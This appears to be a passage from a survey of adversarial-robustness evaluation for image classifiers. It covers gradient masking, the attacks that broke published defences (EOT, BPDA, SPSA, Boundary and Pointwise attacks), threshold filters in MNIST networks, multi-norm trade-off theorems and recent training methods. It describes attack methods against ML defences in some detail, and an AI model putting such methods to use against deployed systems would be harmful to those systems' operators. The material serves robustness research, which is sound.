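Here t is a random transformation and E is the average over all of them. The attack estimates the right-hand side from a few random samples at each step, just as training a network estimates the gradient over the whole dataset from small random batches. Athalye and colleagues used this method, called expectation over transformation, to reduce the defence's accuracy to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a wrong answer ten times out of ten, so luck does not explain the result.

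Another random defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some of the network's units each time it runs. The original test used a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. A later attack averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step and fixed a division by near-zero numbers that had made the gradients explode. It reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with perturbations limited to 0.031.

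### Long computations and SPSA

PixelDefend tries to clean an image before classifying it, by searching for a nearby image to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Computing a gradient through this search means multiplying the slopes of a long chain of operations, so the result easily becomes too small or too large to use. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000. PixelDefend's inventors thought this made attacking the complete system impractical.

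Uesato and colleagues attacked it with SPSA, which needs no gradient. For a random pattern v of +1s and −1s and a move of size h, its estimate of the slope is

g = v · [L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / (2h)

The loss L was the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score. Unlike cross-entropy, this gap does not flatten out when the model is confident. SPSA's two evaluations can fall on opposite sides of a jump in the loss, so it can also get past defences that work in jumps. A longer computation between input and output only makes the attack slower.

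SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10%. Athalye and colleagues attacked their own implementation with BPDA, treating the cleaning step as if it changed nothing, and reduced accuracy to 9%, from the 46% its inventors reported. The starting figures differ because the two groups implemented and tested the defence differently, but their attacks, which have little in common, reduced accuracy to almost the same level.

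### How many defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely. The seventh, Defense-GAN, cleans images with a generative model and kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. They showed that adversarial examples also exist among the images this model can produce, so perfect cleaning would leave them unchanged. Defense-GAN's imperfect search for a matching image removed many of them by accident.

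Uesato and colleagues worked independently and chose partly different defences. Some results from both groups are below. The "before" figures come from the original tests or a replication of them.

| Defence and dataset | Obstacle to the original attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Jumps | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
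| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Jumps | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Image quilting and similar transformations, ImageNet | Jumps and randomness | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | Jumps | 15% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Long computation | 75% | under 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
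| High-level guided denoiser, ImageNet | None | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |

The denoiser in the last row is an ordinary neural network that cleans the image, and it does not mask its gradients. The defence had won a competition in which attackers did not know what they were attacking. Its inventors had tested it only with adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network.

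Both groups also tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and neither broke it. Athalye and colleagues list its accuracy as 47%, in line with the original claim. Uesato and colleagues found that this network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA, which uses a different kind of search, and 47% under PGD. At the perturbation limit tested, SPSA found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of images.

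A defender might still value masking because it makes attacks require more computation. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that attacking PixelDefend with SPSA takes a lot of computation, and that further adversarial examples may remain unfound for this reason. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. In their view, a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. A large enough increase in computation could matter to a real attacker, but a clever attacker can quickly remove that increase, as the computation saved by BPDA shows.

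### Sharp curvature and second-order attacks

The loss can be hard to maximize even when its gradient is accurate. If the loss curves sharply, the best direction changes within a single step, and the attack needs many small steps to follow it. Lee and Chandrakasan saw an effect of this kind in a CIFAR-10 network that they trained with increasingly strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. After five iterations of PGD at an l2 limit of 0.5, the network's accuracy was 7.11%, against 0.12% for a network without the penalty. After 100 iterations, its accuracy was below 0.1%, so the apparent benefit of weight decay at five iterations came from stopping the attack too early.

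To find out whether curvature information could speed up the attack, they used it to choose PGD's starting point. The gradient changes fastest along the principal eigenvector of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. They approximated this direction from a random unit vector d and two gradients:

Hd ≈ [∇L(x + hd) − ∇L(x)] / h

The attack takes its first step in the direction of Hd, scaled to unit length. With five gradient computations in total, this start lowered accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%, and BFGS, a related method, lowered it to 3.60%. Plain PGD lowered accuracy below both figures when given more iterations, so here the curvature information reduced the computation needed but did not reveal adversarial examples that gradients alone could not find.

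Li et al. (2018), in *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, report an attack that lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained models more than existing methods do. One of its successes was on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD. Second-order and gradient-free attacks both found many l2 adversarial examples for that network that gradient descent had missed. *Hessian-Free Second-Order* argues that training on first-order examples can hardly make a model more robust, especially against second-order attacks.

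### The MNIST network and its threshold filters

Mądry and colleagues had attacked that network with PGD in l2 as well as in l-infinity, and reported that fooling it on half of the images took an l2 change of more than 5. Schott and colleagues needed a change of only 1.4 when they used Brendel and colleagues' gradient-free Boundary Attack. The median change for an undefended network was about 1.1, so almost all of the apparent l2 robustness came from PGD's failure to find smaller changes that fooled the network.

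Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explained the failure by looking at the few filters that still have an effect in the network's first layer. For a pixel x, each computes either ReLU(a(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(a(x − 0.7)), with a positive constant a. In the network whose weights Mądry and colleagues had kept secret, the three filters were approximately

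- ReLU(0.6(x − 0.3))
- ReLU(1.34(x − 0.3))
- ReLU(0.86(x − 0.7))

For a pixel darker than 0.3, all three filters return zero and have zero slope. The lower threshold equals the l-infinity limit used in training. MNIST pixels are mostly black (0) or white (1). An l-infinity attacker can raise a black pixel no higher than 0.3 and reduce a white one no lower than 0.7, so the filters never switch for these pixels. The remaining loss is flat but smooth, and PGD can search it easily.

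An l2 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels white, since √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2. Each of those pixels changes the output of the second filter from 0 to 0.94. But the slope at a black pixel is zero whether or not changing that pixel would change the label, so the attacker can't use the gradient to choose the four. An image with 784 pixels has about 15.6 billion sets of four. Spreading the budget evenly doesn't work either, because it raises each pixel by only 0.07, which crosses no threshold.

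The Boundary Attack avoids this problem because it starts beyond the thresholds, from an image that the network already misclassifies, and moves towards the original. It therefore never has to find the thresholds from the flat side. The Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues introduced, works similarly. It adds random black and white pixels until the network makes a mistake, then resets the changed pixels one by one, keeping each reset if the image stays misclassified. The median number of pixels it changed was four on Mądry and colleagues' network, compared with nine on the undefended network.

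Tramèr and Boneh trained several networks using Mądry and colleagues' design and measured their accuracy on 1,000 test images. They limited perturbations to 0.3 in l-infinity, 10 in l1 and 2 in l2. Their l1 gradient attack, SLIDE, is a version of PGD that changes many pixels at each step. The standard l1 version changes only one, so it makes slow progress. They ran PGD and SLIDE for 100 steps with 40 restarts. Their gradient-free attack in l-infinity was Boundary Attack++, a later variant of the Boundary Attack.

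| Network trained against | l-infinity: PGD | l-infinity: gradient-free | l1: SLIDE | l1: Pointwise | l2: PGD | l2: Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 72.1% | 11.0% | 31.0% |
| l-infinity PGD | 91.1% | 98.5% | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| l1 attack | 0.0% | 43.5% | 78.6% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 69.7% |
| l2 PGD | 0.4% | 78.5% | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% |

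In most rows, the gradient attack is the stronger of the pair, as expected, because it has more information. The exception is the network trained against l-infinity PGD, where the gradient-free attacks lower accuracy by over 50 points more than the gradient attacks in l1 and over 60 points more in l2. In l-infinity, PGD is still the stronger attack on this network. The network therefore masks its gradients for two perturbation sets but shows no sign of doing so for the third, so calling a network free of masking makes little sense without naming the perturbation set.

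Tramèr and Boneh also plotted the loss around individual images, along the direction PGD had taken and the direction in which a gradient-free attack had succeeded. The loss stays flat for a long stretch and then rises suddenly, like a step. In their examples, the successful direction was at right angles to PGD's. Li et al. had attributed PGD's failure to the network's small gradients. Tramèr and Boneh object that this would not explain why PGD does so well in l-infinity. Gradient size alone should not matter much in l2 either, since l2 PGD usually scales the gradient to a fixed length before each step. The thresholds explain both PGD's success in l-infinity and its failure in l2.

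Some gradient-free attacks fail here. SPSA would have to change a black pixel by more than 0.3 for the threshold to affect its estimate. Schott and colleagues ran several gradient attacks with numerically estimated gradients, changing one pixel at a time and trying different step sizes. At an l2 limit of 1.5, accuracy was 88% under PGD, with either exact or estimated gradients, and 37% under the Boundary Attack. Moving a single pixel across its threshold may not change the loss enough to guide the search, even when moving four pixels together changes the label.

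The thresholds suit MNIST because its images are nearly black and white. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, Tramèr and Boneh found no comparable masking. Their network trained against l-infinity PGD was again weak against l1 changes, but SLIDE revealed this by reducing accuracy to 19.4%, while the Pointwise Attack reduced it only to 52.7%.

### How training can reward masking

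The network learned the threshold filters because they lowered the training loss. They make it more robust in l-infinity. In l2 they provide almost no protection, but they still lower the loss that a gradient attack finds. In the table's l2 PGD column, the network trained against l-infinity attacks scores 78.1%, higher than the 74.7% of the network trained against l2 attacks. When all the l2 attacks are combined, the first drops to 11.3% and the second to 71.8%.

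The network trained on l2 attacks therefore did not reach the best solution to its training problem. Learning the thresholds would have lowered its training loss but made it far easier to fool. In this case, training against first-order attacks produced a robust network partly because the optimisation stopped at a solution with a higher training loss. A better optimiser or a different starting point might have led the network to learn the thresholds.

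This happened when Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on gradient attacks in all three norms. For each training image, they generated one adversarial example per norm and trained on whichever had the highest loss. To resist l-infinity changes, the network learned thresholds. The thresholds also stopped the l1 and l2 gradient attacks from finding good examples to train on, and the loss looked low in all three norms.

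The finished network appears reasonably robust under gradient attacks alone, with 71.7% accuracy under l-infinity PGD, 70.0% under the strongest l1 gradient attack and 71.8% under the strongest l2 one. Adding gradient-free attacks lowers the l1 figure to 62.6% and the l2 figure to 56.0%. Accuracy is 52.4% if the attacker can choose the most damaging of the three norms for each image. A variant that trained on all three examples at once reached 49.9%.

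Masking is only part of the reason for these low figures. Tramèr and Boneh also prove that, for some pairs of changes, no classifier can resist both on certain data. But the gap between the results of the gradient attacks and those of the full set of attacks is a measurement error, which the training procedure rewarded. Researchers had previously associated masking with training on one-step attacks such as FGSM, and thought that training on strong first-order attacks such as PGD avoided it.

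Training on gradient-free attacks would remove the incentive to mask gradients. However, adversarial training runs an attack on every batch of images, and Uesato and colleagues estimate that gradient-free methods like SPSA are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient methods. Tramèr and Boneh also suggest training with certified bounds, but expect these bounds to be weak when they have to cover several norms.

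Schott and colleagues described Mądry and colleagues' network as overfitting to the l-infinity norm. Tramèr and Boneh call this kind of criticism "somewhat unfair", because the network does exactly what it was trained to do. This is a reasonable defence of the network, since Mądry and colleagues stated their perturbation set and the result has held within it through years of attacks. But it does not justify using PGD as a general test, because PGD also produced the l2 figure of more than 5, which was wrong.

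### Warning signs and what they miss

Athalye and colleagues list five observations that suggest masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to gradients succeeds more often than one that has them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
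- Raising the limit on the size of the change does not raise the success rate.

Each describes something that should not happen if the gradient attack works well. With an unlimited budget, for instance, an attacker can replace the image with one from another category, so any failure must come from the attack itself. The original results for thermometer encoding already contained evidence of masking, since adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

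Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case, and the MNIST network shows how much it can miss. In Schott and colleagues' l2 tests at a limit of 1.5, accuracy was 96% under the one-step attack and 88% under the iterative one, which is the normal order. Accuracy was also 96% under random Gaussian noise, which gave no sign of a problem. The iterative attack succeeded more often as the limit grew, and its median change was 4.8. The one-step attack failed on at least half of the images at any size, but an evaluator could easily blame that on the attack having only one step. Only the comparison with a gradient-free attack clearly showed the problem, and that result depended on which gradient-free attack was used. Numerical gradient estimates would have missed the problem, as would adversarial examples transferred from other networks, which left accuracy at 94%.

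Even the right comparison can fail if the evaluator looks only at average accuracy. For the variant that Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three examples at once, the best l1 gradient attack reduced accuracy to 62.4% and the Pointwise Attack to 68.6%, so the gradient attack was stronger on average, as it should be. But the attacks succeeded on different images, and accuracy fell to 53.9% when they combined all their l1 attacks and kept the worst result for each image. For the network trained only against l1 attacks, the same combination lowered accuracy by just 0.1 points from the best single attack. Large differences in which images the attacks fool therefore seem to be a useful sign that a gradient attack is missing adversarial examples.

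Uesato and colleagues propose checking for gradient masking before running any attack. They ask whether the model contains discrete operations, long chains of computation or other features that would make it hard to train by gradient descent, since the same features make it hard to attack that way. With this check, they correctly flagged every defence that they went on to break, and correctly did not flag adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The check would probably miss the masking in the MNIST networks with threshold filters, because these have a standard architecture and acquired their flat regions in training, so an evaluator would have to inspect the weights to find it.

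On small networks, exact solvers can also show how much an attack misses, whatever the cause. Lee and Chandrakasan tested PGD on an MNIST network with a true robust accuracy of 52.40% at an l-infinity limit of 0.4. PGD gave an estimate of 54.96%. Correcting for tiny losses and non-differentiable operations lowered the estimate to 54.09%, which removed about a third of the error. Lee and Chandrakasan could not tell whether the rest came from imperfect corrections or from kinds of masking that nobody has yet described.

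## Robust to one kind of change, vulnerable to another

On a small network, an exact solver avoids the errors of a weak search, but it still searches only the perturbation set the evaluator chooses. Suppose a classifier labels every test image correctly under all l-infinity changes up to some limit. A second classifier could give the same labels throughout the regions these changes cover but mislabel every test image rotated by ten degrees, as long as the rotated images lie outside those regions. Even an exact search of the regions would find no errors in either classifier.

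Robustness in one norm implies a little robustness in the others. A change of l1 or l2 size 0.3 cannot alter any pixel by more than 0.3, so a network that resists all l-infinity changes up to 0.3 also resists all l1 and l2 changes up to 0.3. But that limit is much smaller than the ones Tramèr and Boneh used on MNIST, which were 10 for l1 and 2 for l2.

### Average and worst-case risk

To compare classifiers on several perturbation sets S₁, …, Sₙ, Tramèr and Boneh start from the risk on one set. They write R(f; S) for the share of inputs on which at least one change in S makes the classifier f wrong, which is one minus its true robust accuracy. They then combine the sets in two ways:

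- average risk: R_avg = (1/n) · [R(f; S₁) + … + R(f; Sₙ)]
- worst-case risk: R_max = R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

Worst-case risk is the share of images that a classifier gets wrong when an attacker can choose the most damaging kind of change for each image. It is at least as high as the risk from any single kind of change, and therefore as the average. If noise fools a classifier on 30 images out of 100 and rotation fools it on 30 others, the average risk is 30% and the worst-case risk is 60%. If both fool it on the same 30 images, both risks are 30%. Tramèr and Boneh consider the worst case the more natural measure for security. Many later papers report one minus this risk and call it union accuracy.

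### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh's proof that no classifier can resist certain pairs of changes uses a simple data model from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the input has d + 1 features:

- x₀, the strong feature, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- x₁, …, x_d, the weak features, are independent and normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α.

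If α = 2 and d = 10,000, then η is 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. The sum of all the weak features has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

An l1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip x₀ from 1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2. An l-infinity attacker with a limit of 2η = 0.04 can change x₀ by only 0.04, but can shift every weak feature by that much and move the mean of their sum from 200 to −200. A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists the l-infinity attacker but not the l1 attacker, while the reverse is true of a classifier that relies on the sum.

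Tramèr and Boneh's first theorem shows that no classifier can avoid this conflict. With an l-infinity limit of 2η and an l1 limit of 2, every classifier has an average risk of at least 1/2, which is the risk of a classifier that ignores the input and always answers +1.

The proof needs only one change of each kind. The l-infinity attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, which makes the weak features look as if they came from the opposite label. The l1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀, which does the same to the strong feature. Now consider inputs whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. The l-infinity attacker produces them from inputs with label +1, the l1 attacker produces them from inputs with label −1, and the two groups have exactly the same distribution. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such inputs, and q the probability that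 it answers +1 when the strong feature points to −1 and the weak features to +1. Then

accuracy under the l-infinity change = ½(1 + p − q)

accuracy under the l1 change = ½(1 + q − p)

The two accuracies add up to 1 for any p and q. Other allowed changes can only lower them, so the true robust accuracies on the two sets add up to at most 1. The same two changes work against every classifier, so neither attacker has to search for them, and the bound doesn't depend on the attack algorithm or the amount of computation.

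### The same conflict with rotations and shifts

In a second theorem, the attacker rotates or shifts the image slightly instead of making an l1 perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let the strong feature vary a little around y. The weak features all have the same distribution, so the attacker gains nothing by rearranging them and can only try to hide the strong feature among them. For example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction can put the strong feature in any of 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

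A classifier can resist the movements by ignoring all N positions that the strong feature could reach, but it then relies on weak features alone, which l-infinity noise can reverse. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's average risk across the two attacks is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), so no classifier can do much better than chance on average when N is large. For α = 2, at least 200 weak features and N = 49, one classifier has a risk below 10% against the noise and a different one has a risk below 10% against the movements. They estimate numerically that no single classifier can bring the average risk much below 42.5%.

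These theorems show that robustness against one kind of change does not generally imply robustness against another. They do not prove that a classifier of photographs faces the same conflict. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data are much simpler than real data. In their model, one attacker or the other can reverse each useful feature. People, however, can recognise a cat in a slightly noisy photograph and also in a tilted one, so photographs must contain some information that survives both changes. Finding out whether networks learn to use it requires experiments.

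### Training on two kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 design, each against one kind of change: l-infinity changes up to 4/255, l1 changes up to 2000/255 (about 7.8), or rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. They trained other networks on both l-infinity changes and one of the other two kinds, again keeping the higher-loss example for each image. The table gives worst-case accuracy on 1,000 test images.

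| Network trained against | l-infinity or l1 changes | l-infinity changes or rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity changes only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other kind only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both kinds | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Ceiling without any conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The network in the first row has an accuracy of 71.0% under l-infinity changes alone, so letting the attacker choose rotations as well removes almost all of its robustness. The rotation attack tries all the small rotations and shifts in turn, so a weak gradient search cannot have distorted its result. The drop is even larger on MNIST, where a network with 91.4% accuracy under l-infinity changes of up to 0.3 has 0.2% accuracy when the attacker may rotate and shift the digits instead.

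Training on both kinds recovers most of the loss. The ceiling in the last row is the accuracy a single network would have if it matched each specialised network on its own kind of change and its errors on both kinds fell on the same images. The networks trained on both kinds fall about five points short of this ceiling. They reached 100% accuracy in training, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may be memorising training images because they fail to learn features that resist both changes. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of kinds, since each one needs its own attack on every batch.

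### Mixing two kinds of change

Worst-case risk still covers only attackers who use one kind of change at a time. Tramèr and Boneh also studied an attacker who combines two kinds of change on the same image, using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other, for any β between 0 and 1.

Against a linear classifier, an attacker gains no advantage from mixing two norms over using the more effective one alone. For the earlier classifier with weights (3, −4), an l-infinity change of up to 0.2 lowers the score by at most 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, and an l1 change of up to 0.4 lowers it by at most 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Combining the two changes, each limited to half its maximum size, lowers the score by at most 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, which is less than the l1 change achieves alone. This holds for every linear classifier because the maximum effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the two separate maximum effects,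 so it can't exceed the larger one.

Rotations behave differently, since turning an image half as far doesn't necessarily do half the damage. If a small shift already moves the strong feature to the worst place, the attacker can use the rest of the budget on noise. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this makes the mixed attack strictly stronger in their data model, even against certain linear classifiers. To test this on images, they picked random rotations and shifts within the reduced limits, ran an l-infinity attack on each result and kept the most damaging one. All the networks below had been trained on both kinds of change.

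| Dataset and kinds of change | Accuracy, one kind per image | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity with rotations and shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity with rotations and shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity with l1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The small drop in the last row fits the theory for linear classifiers, which deep networks resemble close to the data. But a non-linear classifier can resist attacks in each norm separately and still have no defence against a mixture. Tramèr and Boneh construct such a case from the strong and weak features, with an l-infinity limit of 3/√d, an l1 limit of 3 and α = 2. One non-linear classifier keeps at least 65% accuracy when the attacker must choose between the norms. An attacker who may mix them can use a third of the l1 limit to set x₀ to 0 and two thirds of the l-infinity limit to centre every weak feature on 0. The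 input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than chance.

Mixtures are also a problem for systems that combine specialised networks. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a system could send images with black edges to a network trained on rotations and all others to a network trained on noise. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this system would have the best possible average risk. But an attacker could defeat it by rotating an image slightly and then adding noise, because the system would send the image to the rotation-trained network, whose accuracy under l-infinity noise of 4/255 is 0.0%.

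### Large changes that are hard to see

An evaluator might hope to cover other kinds of change by enlarging a single l-infinity set. Sharma and Chen give a reason why this fails on MNIST. They used EAD, an attack that looks for a change δ with a low value of

c · g(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here g is low when the model gives a wrong label the highest score by a chosen margin, and c and β are weights. The l1 term favours changes that leave most pixels unchanged. Sharma and Chen built their adversarial examples on three undefended networks and tested them on the network Mądry and colleagues trained at an l-infinity limit of 0.3. Since the gradients came from the undefended networks, flat regions in the defended one could not disrupt the search.

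With a moderate margin, EAD's examples fooled the defended network on 94.5% of 1,000 test images. The changes had an average l-infinity size of 0.97, so some pixels went almost from black to white or back, but their average l1 size was only 34. PGD succeeded on 99.9% of images at an l-infinity limit of 0.8, with an average l1 size of 270. Sharma and Chen compared pictures from the two attacks and judged PGD's noise much easier to see. The EAD pictures in that comparison were the least visible but also the least effective, because they were made with a smaller margin, at which the attack succeeded on 39.9% of images.

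An l-infinity set that contained these examples would need a limit of about 0.8 to 1, but above 0.5 an attacker can turn every digit uniform grey. Sharma and Chen tried training the network at larger limits, and at 0.4 its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unaltered images, the score it would get by calling every digit a one. Under the l-infinity norm, a few strongly changed pixels count as a larger change than faint noise over the whole picture, even where people would notice the noise more.

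One alternative is to limit a perceptual distance, which estimates how different two images look to a person. Researchers have built attacks that limit, for example, the perceived difference in colour instead of the numerical difference between pixels. This brings the perturbation set closer to what defenders care about, but how close depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Some perceptual distances compare a neural network's internal responses to the two images, so an attacker may be able to exploit mistakes in the distance as well as in the classifier. People can also recognise objects through changes they plainly see, such as snowfall, and a limit on visible difference would exclude many of these changes.

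### Kinds of change that nobody trained for

Defenders cannot train on every kind of change, so some researchers test networks on kinds left out of training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used six: l1 changes, elastic warping, changes to an image's compressed JPEG form, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker optimises each one against the network. In the snow attack, the attacker adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and light snow chosen this way does more harm than heavy random snow.

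Kang and colleagues scored each network by its accuracy over six sizes of an attack, as a percentage of the accuracy that training against the same attack achieves. The results below are for networks trained at increasing l-infinity limits on a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

| l-infinity training limit (out of 255) | Accuracy on original images | Score against l-infinity changes | Mean score on the six other kinds |
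|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against l-infinity changes also helps against the other kinds, up to a limit of 4. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 increases the l-infinity score by 17 points but lowers the mean score on the other kinds by almost 5. An evaluator who looked only at the l-infinity score would choose the network trained at 16, although the one trained at 4 is more robust to the other kinds on average and more accurate on ordinary images. Training against l2 changes gave a better mean score of 50.7. Training on both kinds together took twice as much computation and raised the mean only to 50.9.

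In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published an expanded version of the paper with eighteen new attacks. All of them use PGD to adjust the settings of a distortion, such as the colours of overlaid polygons, instead of changing the pixels directly. They are therefore first-order attacks, and they succeed against networks that withstand first-order attacks in l-infinity. The main measure is the average accuracy over eight kinds of change. A study with human participants checked whether people could still recognise the objects at the strength used. The table also gives each network's lowest accuracy among the eight, because its worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than that.

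| Network | l-infinity accuracy (4/255) | Average over eight kinds | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on l-infinity changes | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on l2 changes | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, trained on l-infinity changes | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
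| DINOv2 ViT-large | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

DINOv2, a large model trained mostly on unlabelled images, has the best average despite low l-infinity accuracy. It differs from the other networks in size and data as well as training method, so the comparison does not show that adversarial training is useless. Among the three ResNet-50 networks, which share a design, adversarial training clearly raises the average. But both adversarially trained ResNets have almost no robustness to the kind of change they handle worst, and neither the l-infinity accuracy nor the average shows this.

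A benchmark like this still covers only a finite list of attacks. Once developers train on those attacks, it no longer measures robustness to unforeseen changes, which is why Kang and colleagues advised against using their six attacks in training.

### Recent multi-perturbation results

Methods for training on several norms have improved slowly since 2019. A network trained against l-infinity changes quickly loses that robustness when it is then trained on l1 examples. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) starts from such a network. For each image on which the network still resists the l-infinity attack, the method pulls the network's output on the l1 example towards its output on the l-infinity example. It also trains the network on the worse of the two examples.

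Their best CIFAR-10 network has a union accuracy of 53.3%, with limits of 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity. Its accuracy under l-infinity changes alone is 54.7%, so adding the other two norms lowers accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, their best union accuracy is 29.1%. All these figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

Jiang and Singh also tested a somewhat smaller CIFAR-10 network on six kinds of change that it had not trained on, including snow, fog and warping. Its average accuracy was 50.9%, compared with 46.2% for a network trained only on l-infinity changes. Its union accuracy was 26.1%, compared with 19.1%. Training on more norms helped somewhat against these other kinds of change, but an attacker who could choose any of the six could still fool the better network on about three images in four.

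*S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's method with a penalty on correlations between a network's weights, and reports two further small gains. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% with limits of 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 2/255 in l-infinity, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with limits of 12, 1.5 and 8/255. Changing the limits shifted union accuracy by more than 20 points, while adding the penalty shifted it by less than one, so union accuracies from papers with different limits are little help in judging which method is better.

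*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) keeps several specialised versions of a network's most important layers and uses a small router to choose one for each image. An attacker could try to make the router choose a version that is weak against the type of change being used. To limit this risk, the method excludes versions that do very badly on any of the three norms. It raised union accuracy over the strongest earlier method tested by 2.37 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by 2.13 points on a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

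Training on more kinds of change does not always improve robustness overall. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network and measured, across 21 attacks, how training against one attack affects robustness to others. Training on norm-limited changes improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which recognisably alter the content of an image, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited changes. The sum of the measured effects on robustness was negative.

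Papers also use the word "union" for different quantities. *Generalist++* (2025) reports a "union robustness" that averages the accuracies under l-infinity and l2 attacks, which corresponds to average risk. Average and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Tramèr and Boneh's l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network has an average accuracy of 40.0% over l-infinity changes and rotations, but a worst-case accuracy of 8.7%.

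### The case for a narrow threat model

Sharma and Chen called the l-infinity limit in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST competition an unrealistic constraint on the attacker. One reply is that a narrow, clearly stated perturbation set makes a robustness claim testable. Anyone can check whether an altered digit stays within 0.3 of the original, and years of attacks on that network were informative because everyone agreed on the limit. A claim that a network resists every change that preserves an image's meaning cannot be tested this way, because nobody can write down the set of such changes. Kaufmann and colleagues also gave each of their distortions a precise limit.

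This reply is sound as long as readers take the result as a statement about the set of perturbations tested. Kang and colleagues complain that much of the literature treats l-infinity tests as comprehensive, and their results show how that reading leads to the wrong choice of network. A narrow set can also be right for a particular system. If a scanner straightens every page before a classifier reads it, the developers may reasonably leave rotations out. The developers of an ad blocker, however, can't choose which perturbations advertisers use, and online advertisers have altered the pixels of their adverts to get past blockers trained on earlier ones.

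## Testing with many different attacks

Once an evaluator has chosen a perturbation set, the remaining risk is searching it poorly. Evaluators usually address this by attacking every input with several dissimilar methods and counting the input as robust only if all of them fail. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the best-known suite of this kind, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks.

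Combining attacks tightens the upper bound on true robust accuracy. A robust input survives every attack that makes only allowed changes, so adding an attack can only remove non-robust inputs from the count. The bound is exact only if every non-robust input is defeated by at least one attack in the suite, and running the suite cannot confirm this. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that computing the exact figure under norm limits is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known efficient method can always find it.

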